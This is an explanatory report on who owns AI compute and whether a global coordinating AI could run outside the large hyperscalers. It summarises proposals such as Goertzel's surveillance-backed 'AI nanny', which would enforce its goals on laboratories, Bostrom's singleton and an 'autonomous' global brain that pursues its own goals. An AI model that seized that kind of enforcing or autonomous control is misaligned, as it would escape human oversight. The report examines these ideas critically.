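# Who controls AI infrastructure, and could a global coordinating AI be built outside the large operators?

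## What would a global coordinating AI be, and what would it run on?

Large AI systems run in data centres, which are buildings full of specialised chips, and five companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity. Some philosophers and engineers have proposed or predicted AI that would help the whole world act together by finding treaties that rival states can accept, dividing scarce resources, and stopping anyone from building a catastrophic weapon. Whether such a system could run on machines that the large companies don't own depends partly on what it is supposed to do.

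"Global coordinating AI" is a working term, since the literature has no standard one. It means an AI system, or a set of systems acting as one, that helps settle, allocate or enforce what many states, firms and people do together worldwide. The definition excludes an AI that schedules one company's lorries, and it excludes a translation service with users in every country, because the service coordinates nobody. It sets no minimum level of intelligence, and it covers some modest systems as well as some very alarming ones.

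### Where the idea comes from

The most abstract precursor of a global coordinating AI is the singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers give one another preferential treatment, or a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human). Bostrom imagines that such a machine might stay nearly invisible, guaranteeing security and a few other background conditions while people pursued their own aims. On his account, any singleton could solve global coordination problems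 such as arms races, in which each state arms because the others do, and all of them end up poorer and less safe.

A singleton may involve no AI at all, but it must have supremacy, which a global coordinating AI does not need. For example, an AI that brokers a fishing agreement among forty states coordinates a good deal, but it is not a singleton if a forty-first state can ignore it.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes an "AI nanny" that would be somewhat more intelligent than people, connected to surveillance systems worldwide and in control of a very large number of robots. Its builders would give it fixed goals. It would block technologies that threatened its work, avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them beforehand, and hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel wanted it to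 delay the Singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence rapidly grows far beyond human intelligence, so that people would have time to work out how to survive it. In the abstract of a journal paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he also allows for a nanny that would prevent the Singularity permanently.

His argument has five premises:

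1. Nobody can practicably halt the advance of technology.
2. As it advances, small groups can do greater damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. Humans will become less and less able to monitor what everyone is building.
4. A nanny is much easier to build than a technology that would reliably bring about a good Singularity.
5. A permanent or very long halt to new technology is undesirable.

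Goertzel treats the fifth as a value judgement and the rest as likely but uncertain. The fourth looks the weakest, because a machine with worldwide surveillance and a robot workforce needs the right goals from its first day, and specifying goals is much of what makes the more ambitious project hard. Goertzel concedes that this problem has no perfect solution. He proposes that the nanny stay open to the suggestion that it has misread its instructions, but admits that it could misread that instruction too.

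Someone would have to build a nanny on purpose, but the philosopher Susan Schneider describes a global brain that might grow without a plan. In her Global Brain Argument, from *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (Schneider, 2024), AI keeps improving until some systems are "hyperintelligent". This term covers superintelligence and also "savant" systems, which beat people at some tasks and fail oddly at others, as current chatbots do. One or more of these systems becomes a global brain, with an integrated presence across the internet and links to the leading apps and search engines. People then become nodes in it by giving it information and receiving feedback from it, and a phone with a social media feed is enough for that.

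Schneider thinks that hyperintelligent systems and human nodes exist already. She is less sure whether a global brain does, because it could have hidden capacities, but she expects one within five to ten years if none exists yet. That claim is hard to test, and her distinction between two sorts of global brain is more useful here. An organisation controls a "leashed in" global brain, while an "autonomous" one forms and pursues its own goals. Her running example is the family of services that belong to Alphabet, Google's parent company, so a leashed-in global brain might well begin inside one of the five largest owners of data centres. She also worries about hybrids that emerge when rival companies' services interact, which no single company or government would have the authority to control. Neither sort of global brain is automatically a global coordinating AI, because a system such as a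 feed can influence a billion people without settling anything between them.

The remaining idea is to use many AI agents instead of a single system. An AI agent is a program that takes actions for someone, such as booking a room or writing and running code. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, suggest that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which has it alone. In their example, one agent takes on a financial report and delegates the work. A second agent finds the company filings, a third extracts the figures, a fourth analyses the trend, and the first assembles the result. The agents need a protocol, which is a set of common rules for exchanging messages. Two protocols already in use are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each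 other. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) describes an industry body, the Agentic AI Foundation, that has brought companies together around such standards.

Wei and Li (2025), in *Intelligent System of Emergent Knowledge*, propose a planetary version of this, in which seven billion human and artificial agents work as equals in a network with no privileged centre. A user publishes a task, and the network finds and recruits suitable agents. They carry out the work and are paid, and ratings feed back into each agent's reputation. An agent also puts down a deposit equal to *S*₀ × *τ* × (1 − *R*), where *S*₀ is a base amount, *τ* rises with the complexity of the task and *R* is the agent's past performance on a scale from 0 to 1. An agent with a perfect record therefore puts down nothing, so the deposit seems unlikely to deter someone who builds up a good reputation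 before cheating. Payments use the project's own digital token, which makes the paper partly a prospectus, and it reports no test near the scale it describes.

A network like this could still depend on the large companies despite its decentralized design. A protocol only fixes how agents find, address and pay one another. Each agent has to run on a chip somewhere, and seven billion agents with no central node could all run in the same few companies' data centers.

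### Adviser, allocator, enforcer

These proposals differ most in authority, and a simple test separates them: what happens when one of the parties says no?

If a party can walk away, the system is an adviser or broker. Forethought, a research organisation, describes automated negotiation of this kind. Each party has its own AI to bargain for it, and a neutral system they all trust searches for a deal using confidential information they would never show each other. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* gives two reasons why AI might help. It can process enormous amounts of data quickly, which makes talks among many parties more manageable, and a secure enough system could handle facts that are now too sensitive to share in negotiations.

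An allocator distributes something under rules that the parties accepted beforehand, so the result binds even those who dislike it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two people who want the same holiday accommodation on the same date and whose agents bid for it in a virtual currency. The agent that gives way receives compensation and later spends it on something its user cares about more. The same mechanism would be a global allocator if the bidders were states and they were bidding for vaccine doses. One design under discussion gives every user's agent the same starting budget. However, the paper also cites early evidence that more capable agents negotiate better deals for their users, so equal budgets would not be enough to produce equal results.

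An enforcer can compel others to comply. Goertzel's nanny, for example, would use its surveillance network and robots against a laboratory that refused to give up a forbidden technology.

In practice these categories overlap. If every trade agreement in the world went through one broker, a state that refused its proposals might have no other way to make a trade agreement, and the broker's advice would begin to work like an order.

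### Compute, and who has it

All these systems need compute, the capacity to do AI's calculations, which specialised chips in data centres supply. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a single multiplication. The size of a job is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a machine in FLOP *per second*. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the numerical precision common in AI work. Since data centres contain many kinds of chip, analysts often convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s with the same total peak speed, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

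The conversion from machines to work is a multiplication:

total FLOP = number of H100e × 10¹⁵ × seconds × share of peak speed achieved

The last factor matters because data reach the chips too slowly to keep them fully busy. For example, 1,000 H100e running at 40% of their peak for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) complete about 10²⁴ FLOP.

Developers use compute for training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Inference runs the finished model to produce output. It continues after training ends, for as long as anyone uses the model, and grows with the amount of use. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. An open-weight model is one that the developer lets anyone download and run.

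In this report, a hyperscaler is one of the five largest data-centre owners: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. A neocloud is a smaller company, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rents out AI chips. A frontier developer trains the most capable models of the day, on its own or rented compute. OpenAI is a frontier developer, and Google is both a frontier developer and a hyperscaler. The operator of an AI system is whoever runs the data centres that host it, whether or not they made the model.

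### What chips cannot supply

A global coordinating AI needs a capable model and ongoing inference, which both depend mainly on compute. It also needs data about the parties it coordinates, connections to them, and enough recognised authority for them to take its output seriously, and owning more compute doesn't supply any of these.

Connecting agents is the more tractable problem because protocols such as A2A already exist, but they may not be enough. *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) argues that current protocols let agents communicate without making them coordinate, so agents that each act sensibly can still reach poor outcomes together. In its alternative, an agent shares both its decision and how that decision would change if conditions shifted. In tests on a supply-chain game, a group choosing a film, and a game in which players share a fishery, coordination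 accuracy and efficiency were 41–100% better than with A2A. The fishery game is a relevant kind of problem, but the protocol's designers ran these tests themselves, and the games were small and much simpler than coordinating fishing states that have navies.

Authority is harder, as a small, national example from Albania shows. In September 2025 its government announced an AI minister called Diella. According to GovInsider's *Using bits and bytes to fight corruption*, Diella will eventually handle all of the government's procurement decisions, which would make it an allocator. But two weeks after the announcement, Kayser-Bril found in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that Diella was not really part of the government, and that a decree had made the prime minister, Edi Rama, responsible for it. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, a human procurement expert is to review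 Diella's recommendations at every stage before they become official. Diella is therefore an adviser, despite its title. Removing the human reviewer would make it an allocator, which would require a new rule but hardly any more compute.

No existing institution could issue the decree for the whole world. Goertzel accepts that his "AI Nanny" would need either one party to install it without asking the others, or more cooperation among the most powerful governments than there is now.

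### Three senses of "outside"

A system can be outside the large operators in three senses. It is independent in ownership if they do not own it, in hosting if it does not run on their machines, and in supply if it does not need chips from the suppliers they depend on.

Diella has only the first of these. The National Agency for Information Society, an Albanian state body, built the platform, and Fortune (2025) reports that it began as a virtual assistant on the government's public service website, created in cooperation with Microsoft. GovInsider notes that the agency built it on Azure OpenAI, a service that offers OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. A hyperscaler therefore hosts the system, which depends on whatever chips that company can buy. The Albanian state owns the service and its name, but not the weights of the model that generates its text.

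A system that relies on a hyperscaler for hosting also relies on that hyperscaler's chip suppliers. A government could avoid hyperscalers by running its own model in its own building, but it would still have to wait in the same queue as they do for Nvidia's chips.

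## Who owns the world's AI computing power, and who uses it?

At the end of 2025 the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024. Those figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates who has bought the leading AI chips because the companies rarely publish the numbers.

Google owns the most AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), it held the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world total. Its TPUs (tensor processing units), which Google designs and which no one else owned until 2026, accounted for almost 4 million of those H100 equivalents. The other four hyperscalers got most of their compute from Nvidia.

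The ownership figures stop at the fourth quarter of 2025. Compute capacity has since kept growing, by 2.6 times in a year according to November 2026 headlines in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom, the chip company that supplies the TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of them, half as much as Google's whole TPU fleet nine months earlier. Some of these TPUs no longer go to Google. Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes the Claude models, placed $21 billion of TPU orders in late 2025 and early 2026, and Epoch AI expected it to receive 10–20% of that year's production. The growth in TPUs therefore doesn't show whether Google's share, or the share of the five, has risen or fallen.

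### From chip sales to owners

The estimates begin with a count of chips sold. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI chips every quarter, and Epoch AI splits that revenue among chip models and divides each share by that model's price. It then compares the result with Nvidia's disclosure that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation.

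Working out who bought the chips is harder. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five biggest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but it doesn't say how much each one buys. Epoch AI therefore starts with analysts' estimates of each customer's share. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, 9.3% to Meta, 7.5% to Amazon and 5.6% to Google's parent company. Epoch then adjusts such estimates to fit Nvidia's statements and each customer's reported spending on buildings and equipment. It raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from 11% in 2024 to about 13% in 2025, because a constant 11% would have meant that Meta was spending a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia chips during an AI boom.

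Revenue shares are not quite chip shares, since hyperscalers get a discount. Suppose that they make up a share *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, who pays *P* per chip. The average price is then *P*(1 − *hd*), the hyperscalers' price is *P*(1 − *d*), and each dollar they spend buys

(1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*)

times as many chips as the average dollar. With *h* at 50% and a discount of 10%, that is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. The correction is small, but it favours the companies that already have the most.

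Other owners' holdings are easier to estimate. The neocloud CoreWeave has published chip counts and the electrical capacity of its data centres. SpaceX runs nearly all its AI chips at two sites near Memphis, Tennessee, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and has disclosed a good deal about both. The method assigns Google all TPUs sold up to 2025, Amazon all Trainium chips (Amazon's own design), and Chinese companies as a group all of Huawei's AI chips.

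### How far to trust the numbers

H100e is based on peak speed, so it leaves out a chip's memory, how fast it can move data, and the quality of its software. Epoch AI considers its conversions most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the limit, and they are less reliable for inference. According to the November 2026 estimates in Epoch AI's list, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in one year, while its peak speed grew 2.6 times. H100e is therefore a rather poor guide to how much coordinating a given fleet could do.

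A chip's peak speed also depends on the precision of the arithmetic, and usually doubles when the length of the numbers halves. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) compares chips on 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 reaches 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. This agrees with the figure of about 10¹⁵ used above, which is for 16-bit numbers.

After a chip is sold, it may spend weeks or months in a server factory, in storage or in a half-finished building before it is switched on. Companies had bought about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, and only 12 million if it takes two. CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by the end of the year. This favours the higher figure,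 but CoreWeave may well be faster than most.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips from five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and does not subtract chips that owners have retired. It omits chips designed by Meta and Microsoft, which exist in much smaller numbers. The term "owner" is also loose. For example, the ownership data assign all of Colossus 2 to SpaceX's AI business, although outside investors own part of it.

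Epoch AI's revisions give some idea of how wrong a single figure can be. In January 2026 Epoch AI (2026) raised its estimate of total TPU compute by 36%, and in March it cut its count of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. In April Epoch AI (2026) found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e. That mistake probably explains most of the difference between the 71% and Epoch AI's earlier estimate of about two-thirds, since two-thirds of 21 million is 14 million, which is 70% of 20 million.

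None of this seems likely to change the main finding. If every TPU counted for a quarter less than its rated speed, Google's total would fall by about 1 million H100e, and the five companies' share would fall from 71% to about 69%.

### Owning and using

Companies that own AI chips don't always decide what runs on them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google and Meta own enormous fleets of chips but give only part of them to their AI laboratories, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much computing power these four frontier developers and a fifth, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, which SpaceX acquired), had available for research, training and inference in December 2025.

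| Developer | Compute used, median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Main source of the machines at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
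| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

Epoch AI's documentation shows that the evidence behind these rows varies widely in quality. The evidence for OpenAI is the best. The company disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which can be converted into a chip count using the power consumption of Nvidia's chips. A separate calculation from its reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives a similar result, 1.64 million H100e.

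The estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a figure of 1.4 gigawatts from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. The memo may be biased, since the two companies are rivals, and cloud spending gives another reason to doubt its figure. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI in 2025 but, according to the memo, had about 75% as much power. The difference could be explained if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or rented cheaper chips. One Amazon campus in Indiana, widely reported to have been built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e, so a total of around a million H100e for the company is plausible.

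The estimate for Google DeepMind depends on two guesses. Google has said that about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch's researchers guess that DeepMind's models take up 35% of the cloud half and that DeepMind accounts for 57% of the other half, so its share of the whole is

0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

Google had about 3.4 million H100e in operation, and 46% of that is roughly 1.6 million. The guess for Meta is that a little over half of its fleet served frontier AI, with a range from 33% to 80%. The documentation describes this guess as "vibe-sy". The SpaceXAI row is based on the known contents of the Colossus sites and has the narrowest range, although the documentation gives a slightly higher median of 635,000.

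The median estimates for the five laboratories add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the world's operating compute if 16 million H100e were running, and 51% if only 12 million were. The 51% figure is probably too high, because the longer installation lag it assumes would also lower the estimates for DeepMind and Meta. In its May newsletter, Epoch AI used rougher numbers and estimated 20–30% for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together and about 15% for the laboratories inside Google and Meta. Both sets of estimates suggest that the five laboratories' combined share is probably under half.

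Much of the remainder is used to choose advertisements. Meta's recommender systems, which select the posts and adverts in an Instagram feed, are now large AI models, and analysts guessed in mid-2025 that they used 50–60% of the company's chips. Google has a comparable advertising business, as well as search, translation and maps. Other compute goes to smaller developers of language models, to companies that run open-weight models, and to image generation, biology and robotics. Cloud companies may also use up to about 5% of the world total to run the OpenAI and Anthropic models they sell to their own customers.

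That remainder may not stay available to newcomers. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2025 while the world total roughly tripled. In an illustration from the same newsletter, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and keep quadrupling it each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. It's doubtful that they can keep funding such growth, but they haven't slowed much. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year and OpenAI's at threefold.

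### Renting from a rival

Anthropic rents chips from Google, whose Gemini models compete with its own. Since May 2026 it has also rented from SpaceX, whose Grok models are another competitor. According to Epoch AI's documentation, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 holds over 220,000 Nvidia chips, or about 280,000 H100 equivalents. SpaceX also agreed to lease another 110,000 chips, also about 280,000 H100 equivalents, to Google for $920 million a month from October 2026, and a smaller number to the start-up Reflection AI for $150 million a month. Together the three leases are worth almost $28 billion a year.

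SpaceX has in effect sold some of its own laboratory's computing capacity to two competing laboratories, Anthropic and Google. Its two sites held around 1.4 million H100e in mid-2026. About 1.1 million of that remained for SpaceXAI after Anthropic took its share, and Google's lease reduces the remainder further.

Other AI companies have similar arrangements. xAI trained its Grok 2 model on 20,000 H100s owned by Oracle. Meta has signed contracts with Google, Oracle, and the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius. OpenAI has added Google and Amazon as suppliers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and rents them out again. A Microsoft customer may therefore be using a machine that Microsoft doesn't own. Developers can evidently rent computing power from their rivals, at least when they can pay $15 billion a year.

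Some AI laboratories that rent computing power are becoming owners of it. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, expects the laboratories his company supplies to run their own data centres and be "no different from a hyperscaler" in the long term. Tan sells the chips, so he has a commercial interest in predicting this. Broadcom has arranged with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to enable more than 20 gigawatts of compute for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, about ten times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Under other arrangements, laboratories still use computing power that hyperscalers own. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* describes one that gives Anthropic access to about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's TPU capacity from 2027. If Tan is right, the hyperscalers' share of ownership could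 fall without any increase in the number of companies that decide how the chips are used.

### The other 29%

If the five hyperscalers own 71% of about 20 million H100e, everyone else owns about 5.8 million. Most of that is not free for an independent project, because its owners have other plans for it. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, except for Tesla's figure, which is the company's own from September 2025. The last row is the remainder.

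| Owner | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|
| Chinese companies, through official channels | just over 1 million |
| CoreWeave | 850,000 |
| SpaceX | 550,000 |
| Tesla | 120,000 |
| Buyers of Nvidia chips smuggled into China | 300,000–1.6 million |
| Everyone else | 1.6–2.9 million |

The smuggled chips belong in this table because Nvidia sold them, apparently mostly to server assemblers and small cloud companies in Asia. A larger smuggling estimate would therefore reduce the figure in the last row without changing the hyperscalers' 71%.

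Nvidia's sales provide a rough check on the last row. The company had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, and about a quarter went to buyers that the ownership data don't name. That is about 3.3 million H100e, which is close to the figure in the last row after subtracting the smuggled chips and Tesla's chips from that row.

Neoclouds probably own most of what is left. There are dozens of them, mostly small apart from CoreWeave. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next fifteen in the United States and Europe combined, which would mean those fifteen have less than 850,000 H100e in total. Many neoclouds also fall under what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", a marketing term for projects meant to give countries outside the United States their own computing power. Sales to these projects made up 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Companies usually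 own the projects, though national governments tend to champion them.

The five may also use machines owned by other companies. In the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave's largest customer accounted for 45% of its revenue and its second largest for 20%. Epoch AI is almost certain that these customers were Microsoft and OpenAI.

### Where the machines stand

Eight American companies own about 79% of the world's AI computing power: the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave, SpaceX and Tesla. Smaller American neoclouds would add to that share. These estimates are by owner, not location, and US companies often build data centres abroad.

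Not counting smuggled chips, Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers, and Epoch AI found that their share had been falling. Smuggled chips would raise their share to between 7% and 13%. Most of the computing power they own is probably in China, but they also rent American chips in other countries, which US export rules still allowed in early 2026.

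The largest AI data centre in the world is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and other very large ones are in Indiana and in Abilene, Texas. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to a November 2026 report in Epoch AI's list. Nvidia has said that its sovereign AI customers are mainly based in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. A proper breakdown of computing power by country has to start from customs and production records, as Epoch AI's separate database of chip imports does.

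### What a new project could get

Reflection AI's lease is a useful yardstick, since Reflection is a newcomer and not a giant. The number of H100e that a budget can rent is

yearly budget ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)

Google pays $920 million a month for about 280,000 H100e, or about $4.50 per H100e-hour. If Reflection pays the same rate, its $1.8 billion a year gets it about 46,000 H100e. That rate may be too high to generalise from. In August 2025, three-year contracts cost between $1.30 and $1.60 per H100e-hour, and Epoch AI noted a rise of about 30% in rental prices by May 2026. If contract prices rose by the same 30%, Reflection could rent between 100,000 and 120,000 H100e for the same money.

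So a project that could spend nearly $2 billion a year might obtain 50,000 to 120,000 H100e. That is at most a tenth of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, and about half a percent of the world total or less. It is still at least three times the 16,000 H100s Meta used to train Llama 3 405B, one of the largest known training runs of 2024. But if the project rented this capacity from SpaceX or CoreWeave, it would avoid the hyperscalers and still depend on a large operator.

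Building would avoid that, but a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At the efficiency of recent Nvidia chips, it would hold roughly a million H100e. A tenth of that capacity would cost about $4 billion up front if costs fell in proportion to capacity, which is optimistic.

Money may not be enough, because other buyers want the same chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the hyperscalers' planned capital spending for the year at nearly $700 billion and reported that even this was not buying enough compute to meet demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A project that wanted 100,000 H100e would need only a tiny part of each year's new chips and could probably get them by paying the going rate.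 Matching a frontier developer as of 2025 would take a million, which is between a third and nearly two-thirds of the total held by the scattered owners in the last row of the table. A project of that size would therefore have to order new chips in the quantities that Anthropic and OpenAI do, and bid against them.

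## Why is AI infrastructure concentrated?

Cloud computing is one of the less concentrated parts of the AI supply chain. Amazon, Microsoft and Google receive 61% of world spending on cloud infrastructure. But a single Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, does most of the world's contract chipmaking. A project that avoided every large cloud operator would probably still depend on both companies.

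### From lithography machine to data centre

Making an AI chip begins with lithography, in which a machine uses light to print a circuit pattern on a silicon disc called a wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines (IBTimes Australia, *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030*, 2026). It sold 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026), or about €240 million each. Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC committed to ASML's next generation of EUV machines in the same quarter, so ASML's position looks safe for years.

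TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips other companies design. It held 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter, far ahead of Samsung, at 5.9%, and China's SMIC, at 5.4%, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These shares include simple chips for televisions and power supplies, so TSMC's share of advanced AI chips is probably higher. TSMC also does advanced packaging, which joins a processor and its memory in one unit. The Korean journalist 권 (2026), in *대만 TSMC, 1분기 파운드리 점유율 73%…삼성전자는 7%*, attributes the concentration of AI orders to TSMC's strength in both manufacturing and packaging.

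The memory in that unit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Three companies make nearly all HBM. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) puts SK hynix's share of HBM revenue at half in the second quarter. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) ranks Samsung first and the Chinese company CXMT fourth in the overall DRAM market.

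Nvidia designs most AI chips. Google, with its TPUs, is a distant second in Epoch AI's estimates.

The finished chips need data centres and a great deal of electricity. Oracle alone plans to add 7 gigawatts of data-centre capacity over the next few years, according to *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The article equates one gigawatt with the electricity use of 750,000 American homes.

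Economists often compare markets with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which squares each supplier's percentage share and adds up the squares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + *s*₃² + …

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal suppliers score 1,000. The scores below are calculated from published market shares. The cloud computing shares come from Synergy Research Group, as reported in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) and ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026).

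| Layer | Largest supplier | Next largest | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | none | 10,000 |
| Foundries, Q2 2026 | TSMC, 72.5% | Samsung, 5.9%; SMIC, 5.4% | about 5,350 |
| AI chip design, all sales to end of 2025 | Nvidia, about 65% | Google, about 20% | about 4,700 |
| HBM, Q2 2026 | SK hynix, 50% | Samsung, 33%; Micron, 18% | about 3,900 |
| DRAM, Q3 2026 | Samsung, 38% | SK hynix, 29%; Micron, 21%; CXMT, 9% | about 2,800 |
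| Cloud infrastructure, Q3 2026 | Amazon, 26% | Microsoft, 19%; Google, 16% | about 1,350 |

Every other layer is at least twice as concentrated as cloud computing on this measure. The rows are not strictly comparable, because most measure revenue in one quarter, while the chip-design row measures computing power sold over several years. The HBM shares add up to 101% because of rounding.

### What keeps newcomers out

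High fixed costs are the most familiar cause. If a company spends *F* on research and factories before it sells anything, and then *c* on each unit, its average cost for *q* units is

*F*/*q* + *c*

so the company that sells most can spread *F* most thinly. TSMC is investing $62 billion in 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *純晶圓代工 台積電連連稱霸！連續兩季拿下73%市占率* (2026). Samsung's foundry business, the next largest, had sales of $3.26 billion in the second quarter, or about $13 billion a year at that rate. TSMC's investment is nearly five times as much.

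Samsung's memory business sold $72.8 billion of DRAM in the third quarter, so money alone doesn't explain its foundry's position. The foundry has trouble with yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A wafer costs about the same to process however many of its chips work, so a factory with half its rival's yield pays twice as much per working chip. TSMC gets most of the practice that usually improves yields.

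Further down the chain, the main barrier is the price of data centres and their chips. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) puts the combined 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at $720–740 billion as of October, close to the $725 billion they planned in spring. Amazon accounts for $220 billion. The neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius plan to invest $38 billion and $27 billion, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026) on the investor site aktiencheck.de.

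The giants could pay for this because they already had profitable businesses in advertising, software, retail and ordinary cloud services. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that they can also afford to lose money on AI products for a while, because demand for AI brings revenue to their clouds. But they now have less cash to spare. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell to $62 billion in the latest twelve months from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative for all of them except Microsoft. They are also borrowing heavily. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that they and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

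Large buyers also reserve scarce supplies years ahead. ASML expects demand to exceed its output in 2027 and 2028, and some of its customers already want to order for 2030. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told analysts that leading chipmakers can predict demand so far ahead because their own customers are signing long-term commitments. Hyperscalers therefore help determine how many factories chipmakers build by signing contracts, which a project that does not exist yet cannot do.

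Memory is now expensive and hard for latecomers to secure. Revenue from flash memory, which stores data in AI data centres, rose about 400% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while the quantity shipped rose only 14% (Choi, *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, 2026). The price per bit therefore more than quadrupled. According to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in the third quarter of 2026* (2026), SK hynix has promised at least half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity to 14 large customers, and SanDisk has promised about two-thirds of its shipments for the 2028 financial year to eight. The main new DRAM factories won't start production until 2028 (IT之家, *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元*, 2026).

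A long contract can also hold down the price. TrendForce found that contractual price caps cover about half of all DRAM purchases (박, 2026, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*). Buyers without a cap face the full increase, and TrendForce expected prices to rise another 15–20% in the fourth quarter.

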